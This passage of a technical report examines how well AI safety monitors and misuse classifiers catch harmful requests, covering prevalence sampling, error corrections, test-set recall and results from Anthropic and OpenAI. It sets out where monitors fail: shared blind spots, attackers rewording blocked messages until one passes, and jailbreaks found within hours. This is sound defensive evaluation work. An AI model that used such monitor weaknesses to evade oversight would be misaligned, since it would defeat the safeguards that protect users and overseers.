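Reviewers may also pay less attention if they know that a classifier has already cleared everything they are reviewing. ACEDS lists this as one reason elusion tests overestimate recall, and the Broiler Chicken protocol prevents it by mixing the three groups. The AI company could hide some confirmed cases among its audit conversations. That would keep reviewers alert, and the share they recognised would roughly show how much they overlook.

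An audit applies only to the classifier the company was using at the time. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and U (2026) studied nine years of changes to a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. When a rule raised too many false alarms, its maintainers often added an exception. They added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them only 304 times, and about 87% of exceptions were still in force three years later. If an AI company adjusts its classifier in the same way, the classifier's precision will improve but its recall may fall, and an old audit will not reflect the change.

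## Pinterest's daily samples of all content

Pinterest, a social network where people save and share images, runs a new audit of its content every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The company takes a random sample of everything its users saw that day and estimates how much of that content broke a given rule. The sample can include content that no classifier flagged and no user reported.

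Facebook used to get attention for a different figure, its "proactive rate", which is the share of removed content that its systems found before anyone reported it. For hate speech, the rate rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but Facebook (2021) acknowledged that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and called prevalence its most important measure. On social networks, prevalence usually means the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, so a post with a million views counts a million times as much as a post with one.

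### How the sampling works

Violations are rare, so a simple random sample would be almost entirely harmless. Pinterest uses its classifiers' risk scores to get more violations into the sample, and then corrects for having done so:

1. Each item that anyone saw that day gets a weight, which is its number of views multiplied by its risk score. Pinterest first adds a small constant to the score. This floor gives every item some chance of selection, even if its score is zero.
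2. Software selects items at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights.
3. A language model compares each selected item with the written policy and labels it as a violation or not.
4. To estimate prevalence, Pinterest divides each selected item's views by the item's probability of selection. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.
5. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

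Let C be an item's views, s its risk score and ε the floor. Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The probability p of selecting the item is proportional to C(s + ε), and the estimate is

Prevalence = Σ(CY / p) / Σ(C / p)

where Σ means the sum over all selected items. The views cancel out, so each selected item counts in proportion to 1 / (s + ε).

Suppose 60 of 100 selected items have a score of 0.5, and 12 of those are violations. The other 40 have a score of 0.01 and are all harmless. If we ignore the tiny floor, each high-scoring item counts as 1/0.5 = 2 items and each low-scoring item counts as 1/0.01 = 100. The estimated prevalence is (12 × 2) / (60 × 2 + 40 × 100), or about 0.6%, although 12% of the sample are violations.

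The scores affect which items Pinterest selects, but not how it labels them. If the scores get worse, the estimates become less precise but are still right on average. Dobi and colleagues checked this in a simulation of 300,000 items. When they made the scores much less accurate, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true prevalence, but the confidence interval became 63% wider.

### Efficiency, cost and user reports

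In the same simulation, using the scores raised the share of violations in a sample of 10,000 from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Getting an interval that narrow without the scores would have taken about 3.4 times as many labels. On Pinterest itself, samples for three policy areas contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted only by views.

Relying too heavily on the scores to choose the sample makes the estimate less precise. When the researchers raised the scores to the fourth power, a fifth of the simulated sample were violations, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with ordinary scores because a few low-scoring items counted so much that they dominated the result. Nearly all the simulated violations had high scores, so the simulation is a poor guide to violations that a classifier doesn't recognise at all.

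Pinterest can afford to sample content daily because language models do the labeling. They label roughly 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area, and Dobi and colleagues report that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review and is about 15 times faster.

Pinterest also found that prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, but didn't give a figure. It explains that people fail to report many harms, and that some users don't report content they were looking for. A weak correlation can't show which measure is more accurate.

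Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence levels confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much violating content it misses. Meta does publish prevalence figures. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook was 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

### From prevalence to recall

A company that knows the total amount of misuse can subtract what it caught to find how much it missed. Suppose the AI company reviews a random sample of 10,000 from all its conversations, flagged or not, and finds six cases of misuse. (It can ignore views, since a conversation usually has only one user.) That suggests 6,000 cases among all 10,000,000 conversations. The classifier caught 3,000, so it missed the other 3,000, and its recall is 50%.

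With only six cases, however, the exact 95% interval for the total runs from about 2,200 to 13,100 cases. The company already knows of 3,000, so the FNR could be between zero and 77%. Sampling only unflagged conversations is somewhat more efficient, because it doesn't rediscover misuse the company has already caught. Finding three cases in 10,000 unflagged conversations gave an FNR range of 17% to 74%.

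Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) propose in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that social media companies report recall in this way. The act, an EU law, requires them to publish indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the term. Ordinary accuracy would be a poor choice, because in the researchers' simulation a simple keyword filter classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones.

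They also studied personal attacks in six Reddit forums. In r/politics, 7.0% of visible comments were personal attacks, and moderators had removed 0.77% of all comments. Even if every removed comment was a personal attack, recall was only 10% (0.77 / (0.77 + 7.0)). The same calculation gives 84% for r/legaladvice, but moderators there remove many comments for being off topic, so the true figure is probably lower.

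Wei and colleagues divided the visible comments into eight groups by classifier score and sampled each group separately, which is called stratified sampling. They calculate that this reduces the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%, depending on the forum. A poor classifier would make this reduction smaller but would not bias the result, because people label the sampled comments.

### A two-layer audit

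The AI company could divide its 9,990,000 unflagged conversations into two layers, one with scores just below the threshold and one with all lower scores. Suppose it reviews 10,000 in total:

| Layer | Conversations | Reviewed | Misuse found | Conversations per review | Estimated missed misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below threshold | 90,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 90 | 1,800 |
| Lower scores | 9,900,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 1,100 | 0 |

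The estimated FNR is 1,800 / 4,800, or 37.5%. But by the 3/n rule, a sample of 9,000 with no misuse is consistent with up to about 3,300 missed cases in the lower layer. With that many, missed cases would total 5,100 and the FNR would be 63%.

The 1,800 figure is also uncertain, with an exact interval of about 1,100 to 2,760. If we allow each layer a 2.5% chance of error, the lower layer could contain up to about 4,060 cases, and the upper limit on the FNR is 69%. The lower limit is 27%, because the layer just below the threshold probably contains at least 1,100 missed cases.

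Without layers, a sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain about two of those 1,800 cases. Finding two would put the FNR between 7% and 71%. Dividing the conversations into layers raises the lower limit well above 7% but leaves the upper limit at about 70%.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring conversations, because there are so many of them. One case of misuse in the sample of those conversations would have added 1,100 missed cases to the estimate, as much as 12 more cases in the sample from just below the threshold. With another 89,000 reviews, the company could read every remaining conversation just below the threshold. If that confirmed the figure of 1,800, the upper limit would fall only from 69% to 63%. If the company instead read 89,000 more low-scoring conversations and found no misuse, the limit would fall to 51%.

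Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, describes the same problem in document searches. In his example, a search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a recall of 25%. Reviewers then sample 100 of the 2,000 documents the search returned and 100 of the 100,000 it did not return. The second sample has about a 5% chance of containing nothing relevant, which would make recall look perfect. The average estimate is also too high, at 31%. Webber warns that people evaluating their own search may have an incentive to take a small sample, since it is less likely to reveal relevant documents they missed.

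Pinterest's weights could make this problem worse for the AI company. Suppose the scores average 2% just below the threshold and 0.01% in the lower layer. If the chance of selection is proportional to the score, only about 3,500 of the 10,000 reviews will be of low-scoring conversations. Even if reviewers found no misuse in them, there could still be about 8,400 missed cases, compared with 3,300 in the two-layer audit. Raising the floor by adding 0.1 percentage points to every score would help, because about 8,500 of the reviews would then be of low-scoring conversations.

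*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines the two approaches. It uses layers to guard against unreliable scores, and it uses weights to choose cases within each layer.

Confidence intervals are also hard to calculate when a sample contains no misuse. Pinterest's usual formula would give a standard error of zero, and bootstrapping cannot produce a violation that isn't in the data. Researchers at Facebook found no violations in their sample on many days, because some types occurred in as few as one in 100,000 items. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020) divide the content into groups by score, then add a fraction of a violation and an equal fraction of a harmless item to each group's counts. In tests with at least 20,000 labels for one rare type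 of violation, their upper limits were about right, while bootstrapped ones were too low.

With two groups, their method adds half a violation to each. For the AI company's lower layer, where reviewers found no violations, this gives an estimate of about 550 missed cases. That may be more sensible than zero, but it comes from the added half violation and would be the same whether the true number were 10 or 2,000.

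### When labels are wrong

An AI company could use a language model to label far more conversations than people could read. But the model, like a human reviewer, will sometimes label harmless conversations as misuse.

Let θ be the true prevalence, r the labeller's recall and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that it labels as violations. The measured prevalence is

Measured prevalence = rθ + f(1 − θ)

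If 0.1% of items are violations and the labeller finds all of them, a false-positive rate of 0.1% doubles the measured prevalence to 0.2%, and about half of the apparent violations are false. If the labeller finds only 90% of violations at the same false-positive rate, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure. False positives therefore matter more than missed cases when violations are rare, and Pinterest writes its instructions to the model mainly to avoid false positives.

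In the two-layer audit, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would add about nine false positives to the lower layer's sample and raise the estimated false-negative rate from 37.5% to about 80%.

Changes in how reviewers label content can also look like changes in prevalence. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rises from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work.

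Pinterest compares its language model with a majority vote of three human reviewers before using it for a new policy, and keeps checking a random part of each day's sample. On experts' test cases for one policy, a majority vote of three language models had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer, but its recall was also 5 points lower. The human's false-positive rate must therefore have been at least 2.7%. The rate should be much lower on ordinary content, because test sets often contain many borderline cases. If it weren't, false positives would far outnumber true ones when measuring a prevalence of 0.1%.

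### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the labeller's error rates are known, the company can correct for them. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978, for medical tests. It rearranges the equation for measured prevalence:

θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a language model labels a random sample of 1,000,000 unflagged conversations and marks 1,270 as misuse, or 0.127%. If the model's recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 0.1%, the corrected false omission rate is (0.00127 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.03%. That means about 3,000 missed cases and a false-negative rate of 50%.

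The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected false omission rate | Missed misuse | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.141% | about 14,100 | 82% |
| 0.05% | 0.086% | about 8,600 | 74% |
| 0.10% | 0.030% | about 3,000 | 50% |
| 0.12% | 0.008% | about 780 | 21% |
| 0.13% | below zero | impossible | impossible |

A negative result can mean that the assumed error rates are wrong (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*), but it can also be due to chance. Researchers often replace negative results with zero. In simulations, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that this makes the average estimate too high when few people are infected and the test gives many false positives.

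*Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) reports that 50 of 3,330 people, or 1.5%, tested positive in an early survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. The test had given two positive results in 401 samples known to be negative, a false-positive rate of 0.5%. But the exact interval for 2 in 401 extends to 1.8%, so all 50 positives could have been false. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) likewise concludes that the test results alone could not rule out a prevalence of zero.

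To estimate a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, people would have to check the model's labels on about 100,000 harmless conversations. A company that can do that could use those reviews as an audit instead of relying on the model.

Having people reread only the 1,270 conversations the model marked would take much less work. If they confirmed 270, the company could divide by the model's recall of 90% to get 300 cases in the sample, which again means about 3,000 missed cases overall. The false-positive rate would no longer matter, but the result would still depend on the model's recall.

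### Error rates that vary with risk

The correction can fail if the labeller makes more mistakes on some kinds of content than on others. Dobi and colleagues point out that error rates from a convenient test set may then be wrong for the sample as a whole. They recommend measuring the error rates on a random part of the same sample, using the same weights.

For example, the company may have measured the model's 90% recall on misuse that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 162 of the 270 confirmed cases came from that layer and 108 from the lower one. If the model's recall is only 30% for low-scoring misuse, the sample contained 360 cases in the lower layer, not the 120 implied by 90% recall. The classifier then missed about 5,400 cases in total, not 3,000, and its FNR is 64%.

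Recall may well be lower in that layer, because misuse that one AI system misses may also be hard for another to detect. The company can't easily check this, because it would need to find a good number of low-scoring misuse cases without the model's help. In the two-layer audit, people read 9,000 low-scoring conversations without finding one.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known types of failure. In one batch it flagged nothing, and the Rogan–Gladen correction could not recover the true failure rate.

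Using error rates from a different population can reverse a comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade two other models' answers to exam questions. The graders' error rates differed between the two models' answers, especially in biology. When he corrected both scores using the error rates for one model's answers, the wrong model came out ahead with high confidence in one comparison.

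Fiedler got more stable results with PPI++, a method that starts from human labels on a sample of the population being measured and uses the language model's labels to make the estimate more precise. Other researchers are trying to select more carefully which cases people label. In a test on news headlines, *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reached the same precision with 616 human labels as the best competing method with 742. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation, so even a small human-labeled sample contained many examples of it. If only one unflagged conversation in 3,000 is misuse, a sample of 616 will usually include none.

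## AI classifiers scored on collections of known misuse

Random samples of real traffic contain very little misuse, so AI companies usually estimate recall from a test set of harmful requests that they gathered or wrote. They run the classifier on the test set and report the share it flags. If the company in the running example prepared 1,000 such requests and its classifier flagged 950, the test-set recall would be 95%.

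To estimate the false-negative rate (FNR) for real traffic from the test set, the company has to assume that the classifier catches real misuse as often as it catches the prepared requests. The 3,000 confirmed cases would then be 95% of all misuse, which implies about 158 missed cases and an FNR of 5%. Without that assumption, the test set doesn't narrow the FNR's possible range of 0 to 99.97%.

### Why companies use test sets

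The company knows the true label of every prepared request, and it can prepare as many as it likes. By contrast, if the classifier misses 3,000 cases among 9,990,000 unflagged conversations, reviewers would have to read about 3.3 million conversations to find 1,000 of those cases. Sampling error is also small. If the classifier catches 950 of 1,000 prepared requests, the exact 95% interval for recall is roughly 93.5% to 96.3%.

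A test set may be the only way to measure recall for rare and severe harms. If two of the unflagged conversations ask for help with a biological weapon, an audit sample of 10,000 has about a 0.2% chance of including at least one of them. With a test set, the company can also check the classifier before launch, and again whenever someone adds an exception to reduce false alarms.

But the labels aren't always certain. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a test in which an AI grader decides which images break the rules, based on the consensus of ten judgements. If the grader and the safety models both fail to flag an image that breaks the rules, the test won't count it as a miss.

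### Results from Anthropic and OpenAI

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get forbidden answers from a model. They tested it on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe, a very small classifier, reads the model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text) during every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier also reads the exchange. The system then blocks the answer if a weighted average of the two scores is too high.

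The researchers tested an all-layer probe of this kind on about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The classifiers had not been trained on any exchanges from these red-teamers. With the probe's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded.

An attack success rate can be lower than the false-negative rate, because an attack succeeds only if the model gives a harmful answer and the probe fails to flag it. If the 7,000 exchanges include attempts that would have failed even without the probe, those attempts lower the success rate whether or not the probe flagged them.

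Red-teamers also attacked the finished system, spending an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one technique that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, and none that worked on all eight. This suggests how much effort it takes to break the system, but the result also depends on who is trying. For an earlier version, the regular red-teamers found nothing that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside their programme did.

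OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in July, gives recall directly. Fast classifiers first pick out conversations related to biological and chemical risks or cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then decides whether an answer is dangerous enough to block. The two stages together had the following recall:

| Test set | Prompts | Model's answers | Overall |
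|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same two stages and the same kind of test set. The set combines borderline or possibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations found by OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour the company hadn't seen in traffic.

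A classifier's recall on a collection of known misuse could be higher or lower than its recall on real misuse. Borderline cases in the collection would lower it because they are hard to classify. But a person or system had already noticed the real cases in the collection, so they may be easier to detect than other misuse, just as cancers in men who had a biopsy may be easier to detect than cancers in men who did not.

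### Figures from real traffic

Both companies also publish figures based on real traffic, but these don't measure recall:

| Figure | Result | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that got past Anthropic's probe | about 1.4% | Red-team exchanges |
| Recall of OpenAI's monitors | 94.8% and 80.6% | Test sets |
| Exchanges sent to Anthropic's second stage | about 5.5% | Real traffic |
| Requests flagged by Anthropic's system | 0.05% | Real traffic |
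| GPT-5.6 Sol's answers that would break OpenAI's harassment policy | 8.6 per 100,000 | Simulation using real conversations |

Anthropic's traffic figures come from a month when the system ran as a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. The 0.05% is a flag rate (π). On a service with 10,000,000 conversations, the system would send about 550,000 to the second stage and flag 5,000.

OpenAI's figure of 8.6 cases per 100,000 answers is a forecast of prevalence. The company took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data, replaced the last answer in each with one from GPT-5.6 Sol, and labelled the new answers automatically. Running a monitor on the same answers would give an estimate of its recall on realistic traffic. But if the labelling had a false-positive rate of even 0.01%, it would add 10 false cases per 100,000 answers, more than the 8.6 forecast.

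### When a conversation must pass two stages

In a two-stage system, the second stage can flag only what the first stage sends it. Let r₁ be the share of misuse that the first stage passes on, and r₂ the share of that misuse that the second stage flags. Then

Recall = r₁ × r₂

If the stages catch 95% and 85%, together they catch 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81%. OpenAI's overall figures already include both stages.

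The formula is exact only if r₂ is measured on misuse that the first stage flagged. Suppose the company instead tested each stage separately on the same full test set. Combined recall would then be 80% if the second stage caught everything the first stage missed, and 85% if it missed all of those cases too.

Reviewing only conversations that reach the second stage hides the first stage's misses. Suppose the invented service has two stages, and the first passes on 550,000 conversations. Reviewers sample these, including ones that the second stage cleared, and estimate that it caught 3,000 of about 3,530 cases, or 85%. They learn nothing about the other 9,450,000 conversations:

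| First-stage recall | Missed by first stage | Missed by second stage | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 190 | about 530 | 19% |
| 60% | about 2,400 | about 530 | 49% |
| 20% | about 14,100 | about 530 | 83% |

The reviewers would get the same results in all three situations. To tell the situations apart, they would have to sample conversations that the first stage didn't pass on, as lawyers sample the discard pile.

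Companies can also use test sets to choose the first stage's threshold. For an earlier two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of their red-team examples, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. This ensures a high r₁ for misuse that resembles the examples, but other misuse could be in the 90% of traffic that the second stage didn't check.

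### Recall as an average over types of misuse

Some test-set scores depend on how much of the test set is misuse. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of about 79% to 83% for its safety models on two public test sets. If the classifier in the running example had a recall of 50%, its F1 would be 67% on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, but 37.5% on its real traffic, where false alarms outnumber confirmed cases.

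Recall doesn't have this problem, because it's calculated only from misuse. But it does depend on which types of misuse are common. Let w_k be the share of all misuse that belongs to type k, and r_k the classifier's recall for that type. If there are M cases in total, w_kM of them are type k, and the classifier catches r_kw_kM of those. Adding up the types and dividing by M gives

Recall = Σ w_k r_k

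Suppose recall is 99% for type A, which might be crude requests for malware, and 40% for type B, which might be disguised ones. If the company doesn't know the mix, recall could be anywhere from 40% to 99%:

| Share of misuse that is type A | Recall | Missed cases if 3,000 were caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | about 30 |
| 90% | 93% | about 220 |
| 50% | 70% | about 1,300 |
| 10% | 46% | about 3,500 |
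| 0% | 40% | 4,500 |

A test set with 900 requests of type A and 100 of type B would give an overall recall of 93%, but only because the company chose that mix of requests.

The company could narrow the range by sorting its confirmed cases by type and dividing the number of each type by the recall for that type. If 2,700 are type A and 300 are type B, this gives 2,700 / 0.99 = 2,727 cases of type A and 300 / 0.40 = 750 of type B. The total is 3,477, so the classifier missed 477 cases and its FNR is 14%.

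This works only if the classifier's recall for each type is the same on the test set and in real traffic:

P(flag | misuse, type k, test set) = P(flag | misuse, type k, real traffic)

The condition can fail if the prepared examples of a type are more obvious than the real ones. It also can't be applied to a type that the company left out of the test set. If there were another 3,000 cases of such a type and the classifier caught none, reviewers would still confirm the same 3,000 cases, but the FNR would be 54% instead of 14%. Since the number of such cases is unknown, recall no longer has a lower limit of 40% and could be close to zero.

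Scores for the same model can differ widely between test sets. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time on one of the company's sets of prompts about severe biological risks. The model refused only 10.3% of another set, which attacker models had written to get past earlier GPT models. Both figures measure the model's own behaviour, without any monitors.

An outside test of biology safeguards also gave a lower figure than OpenAI's own. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, prepared requests that it thought a model should refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of them and Astra 82.9%, whereas OpenAI's biology monitors caught 94.8% of the company's test set. SecureBio may have a different standard for what a model should refuse, and it noted that some of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were riskier than others. The 66.2% therefore shows that results depend heavily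 on who chooses the requests, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's figure is wrong.

The mix of misuse can also change in response to the classifier. People who find a technique that works will probably reuse it and tell others, so the types of misuse that the classifier misses will make up a growing share of the total. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity requests in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests, often within hours. The institute's testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact policy, which ordinary attackers can't. OpenAI worked to block the techniques they reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

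### Requests that the model would answer

Most test sets don't distinguish between requests that the model would refuse anyway and requests that it would answer. Missing the second kind does more harm, because the user gets what they asked for. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured recall separately for each kind.

The experiment used 647 harmful requests from three public test sets, with each request worded three ways. AI judges and human annotators checked that all three wordings had the same intent. Karne gave each version to the model Gemma-4-31B-IT eight times and counted the version as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 340 of the 647 requests in one wording, 71 in another and 12 in the third.

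Karne then ran seven monitors on the same requests. Four were text guards, which read only the request, and three used the model's activations. Each had a threshold at which it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless conversations. For the wording that the model answered most often, the results were:

| Monitor | Recall, all 647 requests | Recall, 307 refused | Recall, 340 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 26% | 4% |
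| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 43% | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 45% | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 66% | 24% |

With all three wordings, every monitor caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones. With the wording that the model answered least often, Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the 647 requests and Llama Guard 3 flagged 94%, so a company that tested only that wording would have reported very high recall.

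The problem was also not visible in the AUC. Even for the wording that the model answered most often, five of the seven monitors had an AUC of 0.85 or more, because they scored most harmful requests higher than harmless ones. But many of the harmful requests still scored below the threshold.

An AI company can see which flagged requests its model answered, so it can treat "refused" and "answered" as two types of misuse. If the model refused 2,700 of the 3,000 confirmed requests and answered the other 300, and the classifier's recall matched Qwen3Guard's in the table, there would be about 4,910 refused requests and 1,150 answered ones, including those the classifier missed. The FNR would be 51% for all misuse, but 74% for requests the model answered.

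Real monitors could do better or worse than this. Karne's requests came from test sets, and the monitors judged them without seeing the model's answer. Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems also check the answer, which may reveal misuse that isn't obvious from the request. But a threshold that flags 1% of harmless conversations would produce about 100,000 false alarms in the running example, 14 times as many as the company has now. With a threshold that flagged 0.1%, the text guards' recall was on average 3.5 times as high for refused requests as for answered ones.

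### Monitors with the same blind spots

Companies often use several monitors in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If either of two monitors can block a request, and their recalls are 95% and 85%, together they catch at least 95% of misuse. If their misses are independent, they catch 1 − 0.05 × 0.15, or about 99%.

In Karne's experiment, the misses were usually not independent. For 15 of the 21 possible pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than independence would predict. Karne counted how many got through out of 344 requests that the model refused in one wording but answered in another:

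| Monitors | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful requests that got through |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, the best single monitor | 1% | 153 |
| Best pair, each with its own 1% threshold | 1.8% | 108 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard with a lower threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| All seven together | 1% | 184 |

The best pair of monitors let fewer harmful requests through mainly because it flagged more conversations overall, including harmless ones. When Karne allowed pairs to flag only 1% of harmless conversations, no pair that raised a flag whenever either monitor did performed better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Averaging the two monitors' scores helped for only one pair, which let 133 harmful requests through.

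Karne attributes the overlap to the model and the monitors relying on the same features of the wording. In one test, Karne changed Qwen3Guard's activations to imitate a different wording, without changing the text. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the answered requests, up from 26%.

OpenAI's July figures also suggest that checks on prompts and answers tend to miss the same cases. In biology, its monitors missed 12.3% of cases when judging prompts and 10.3% when judging answers. If these misses were independent, only 1.3% of cases would get past both checks, but overall recall was 94.8%, so 5.2% did. In cybersecurity, 5.1% would get past both if the misses were independent, but 19.4% did. This comparison assumes that all the figures come from the same cases and that a flag on either the prompt or the answer counts as a catch.

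Cunningham and colleagues had more success combining monitors. Their probe and a small classifier together missed fewer attacks than either did alone, and the two made more independent errors than a pair of ordinary classifiers. The researchers chose the best weights using the same test set, which somewhat inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well. Their monitors also read the model's answers, and their test set consisted of deliberate jailbreaks, so the result doesn't contradict Karne's.

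### Retraining, and how far to trust a test score

A company can fix a blind spot once it knows about it. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, which raised its recall from 24% to 98% on new requests that the model answers. Training without the additional wordings raised recall to only 42%. But the retrained guard also flagged more harmless text. Adding harmless requests in varied wordings to the training data reduced these false alarms, and recall was still 89%. The guard also improved on test sets that Karne had not used in training.

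After such training, a high score on similar requests shows that the company has fixed this particular weakness. It gives less information about types of misuse that nobody has thought to include.

The company could therefore assume only that recall on real misuse is at least some fraction of its test-set recall. If the classifier catches 95% of the test set, the company can claim an FNR of at most 50% as long as that fraction is at least 0.50 / 0.95, or about 53%, which is the claim's breakdown value.

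In Karne's experiment, five of the seven monitors fell below the threshold, keeping less than 53% of their recall when the wording changed. Qwen3Guard's recall fell from 99% to 40%. Only WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard stayed above the threshold. To defend its claim, the company would need evidence that real misuse differs less from its test set than Karne's three wordings differed from each other.

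## Anthropic's second detector on the same conversations

A company can run a second detector on its real traffic, instead of preparing a test set, and check how many of the conversations the second detector flags were missed by the first. Anthropic has had such a detector since June 2026, when it began asking Claude to judge its own conversations, a technique it calls self-assessment.

### How self-assessment works

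Zhang and colleagues explain that Anthropic's system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

A separate classifier would have to read the whole conversation again. Claude has just processed the conversation and still has the results in memory, so it only has to process the instruction and write a few words. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that this adds less than 2% to computation, compared with almost a quarter for some separate classifiers.

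According to 凤凰网, Anthropic tested self-assessment as a way to block attacks immediately, but it only reduced the attackers' success rate from 79% to 54%. Attackers could tell which messages it had blocked and reword them until one got through. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background, where users don't see the assessments. Every night the system groups the flags by customer, and accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the safety team.

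### Agreement is not recall

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%.

凤凰网 presents the 78% as the share of violations that self-assessment catches, which would be its recall. But Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with another model:

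Agreement = P(self-assessment flags | stronger classifier flags)

Recall = P(self-assessment flags | misuse)

The two are equal only if self-assessment flags the same share of real misuse as of the stronger classifier's flags. Suppose that in the running example the stronger classifier flagged 5,000 conversations and self-assessment flagged 3,900 of those, or 78%. Its recall could still be almost anything:

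| Misuse among the 5,000 | Misuse that neither flagged | Recall of self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 0 | 78% |
| All 5,000 | 5,000 | 39% |
| Only the 3,900 that both flagged | 0 | 100% |

According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained Claude's self-assessment on example assessments written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded Claude for, among other things, giving priority scores close to Mythos Preview's. This training makes the two models more likely to miss the same kinds of misuse. If Mythos Preview was also the stronger classifier in the test, the 78% partly measures how well Claude learned to copy it.

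Two other results suggest that Claude learned more than a list of examples. Among four models of different sizes, the smallest flagged about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, at the same false-positive rate. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, Claude still flagged nearly as many of those conversations, including at least 80% of the fraud. This is encouraging for types of misuse that nobody thought to include in training. But if a model labelled the test conversations, the experiment would not count fraud that both models missed.

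### What a 1% false-positive rate means for reviewers

As with Karne's monitors, a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 100,000 false alarms in the running example. If there are 6,000 cases of misuse in total and self-assessment catches 78% of them, or 4,680, its precision would be about 4.5%, compared with 30% for the company's original classifier. Reviewers would have to read about 22 flagged conversations for every case they confirmed.

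The false-positive rate is also measured against the stronger classifier, so some apparent false alarms could be misuse that the stronger classifier missed. If one in 100 were, the 100,000 false alarms would include 1,000 real cases.

Grouping flags by account reduces the work. Suppose a harmless user has 20 conversations a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of three or more false alarms in a day is about one in 1,000. Someone who misuses the service in all 20 conversations will almost certainly get at least three flags. In practice, some accounts, such as those of security researchers, probably get most of the false alarms. 凤凰网 reports that administrators can list the software a customer has permission to test, and Claude then flags only attacks on other targets.

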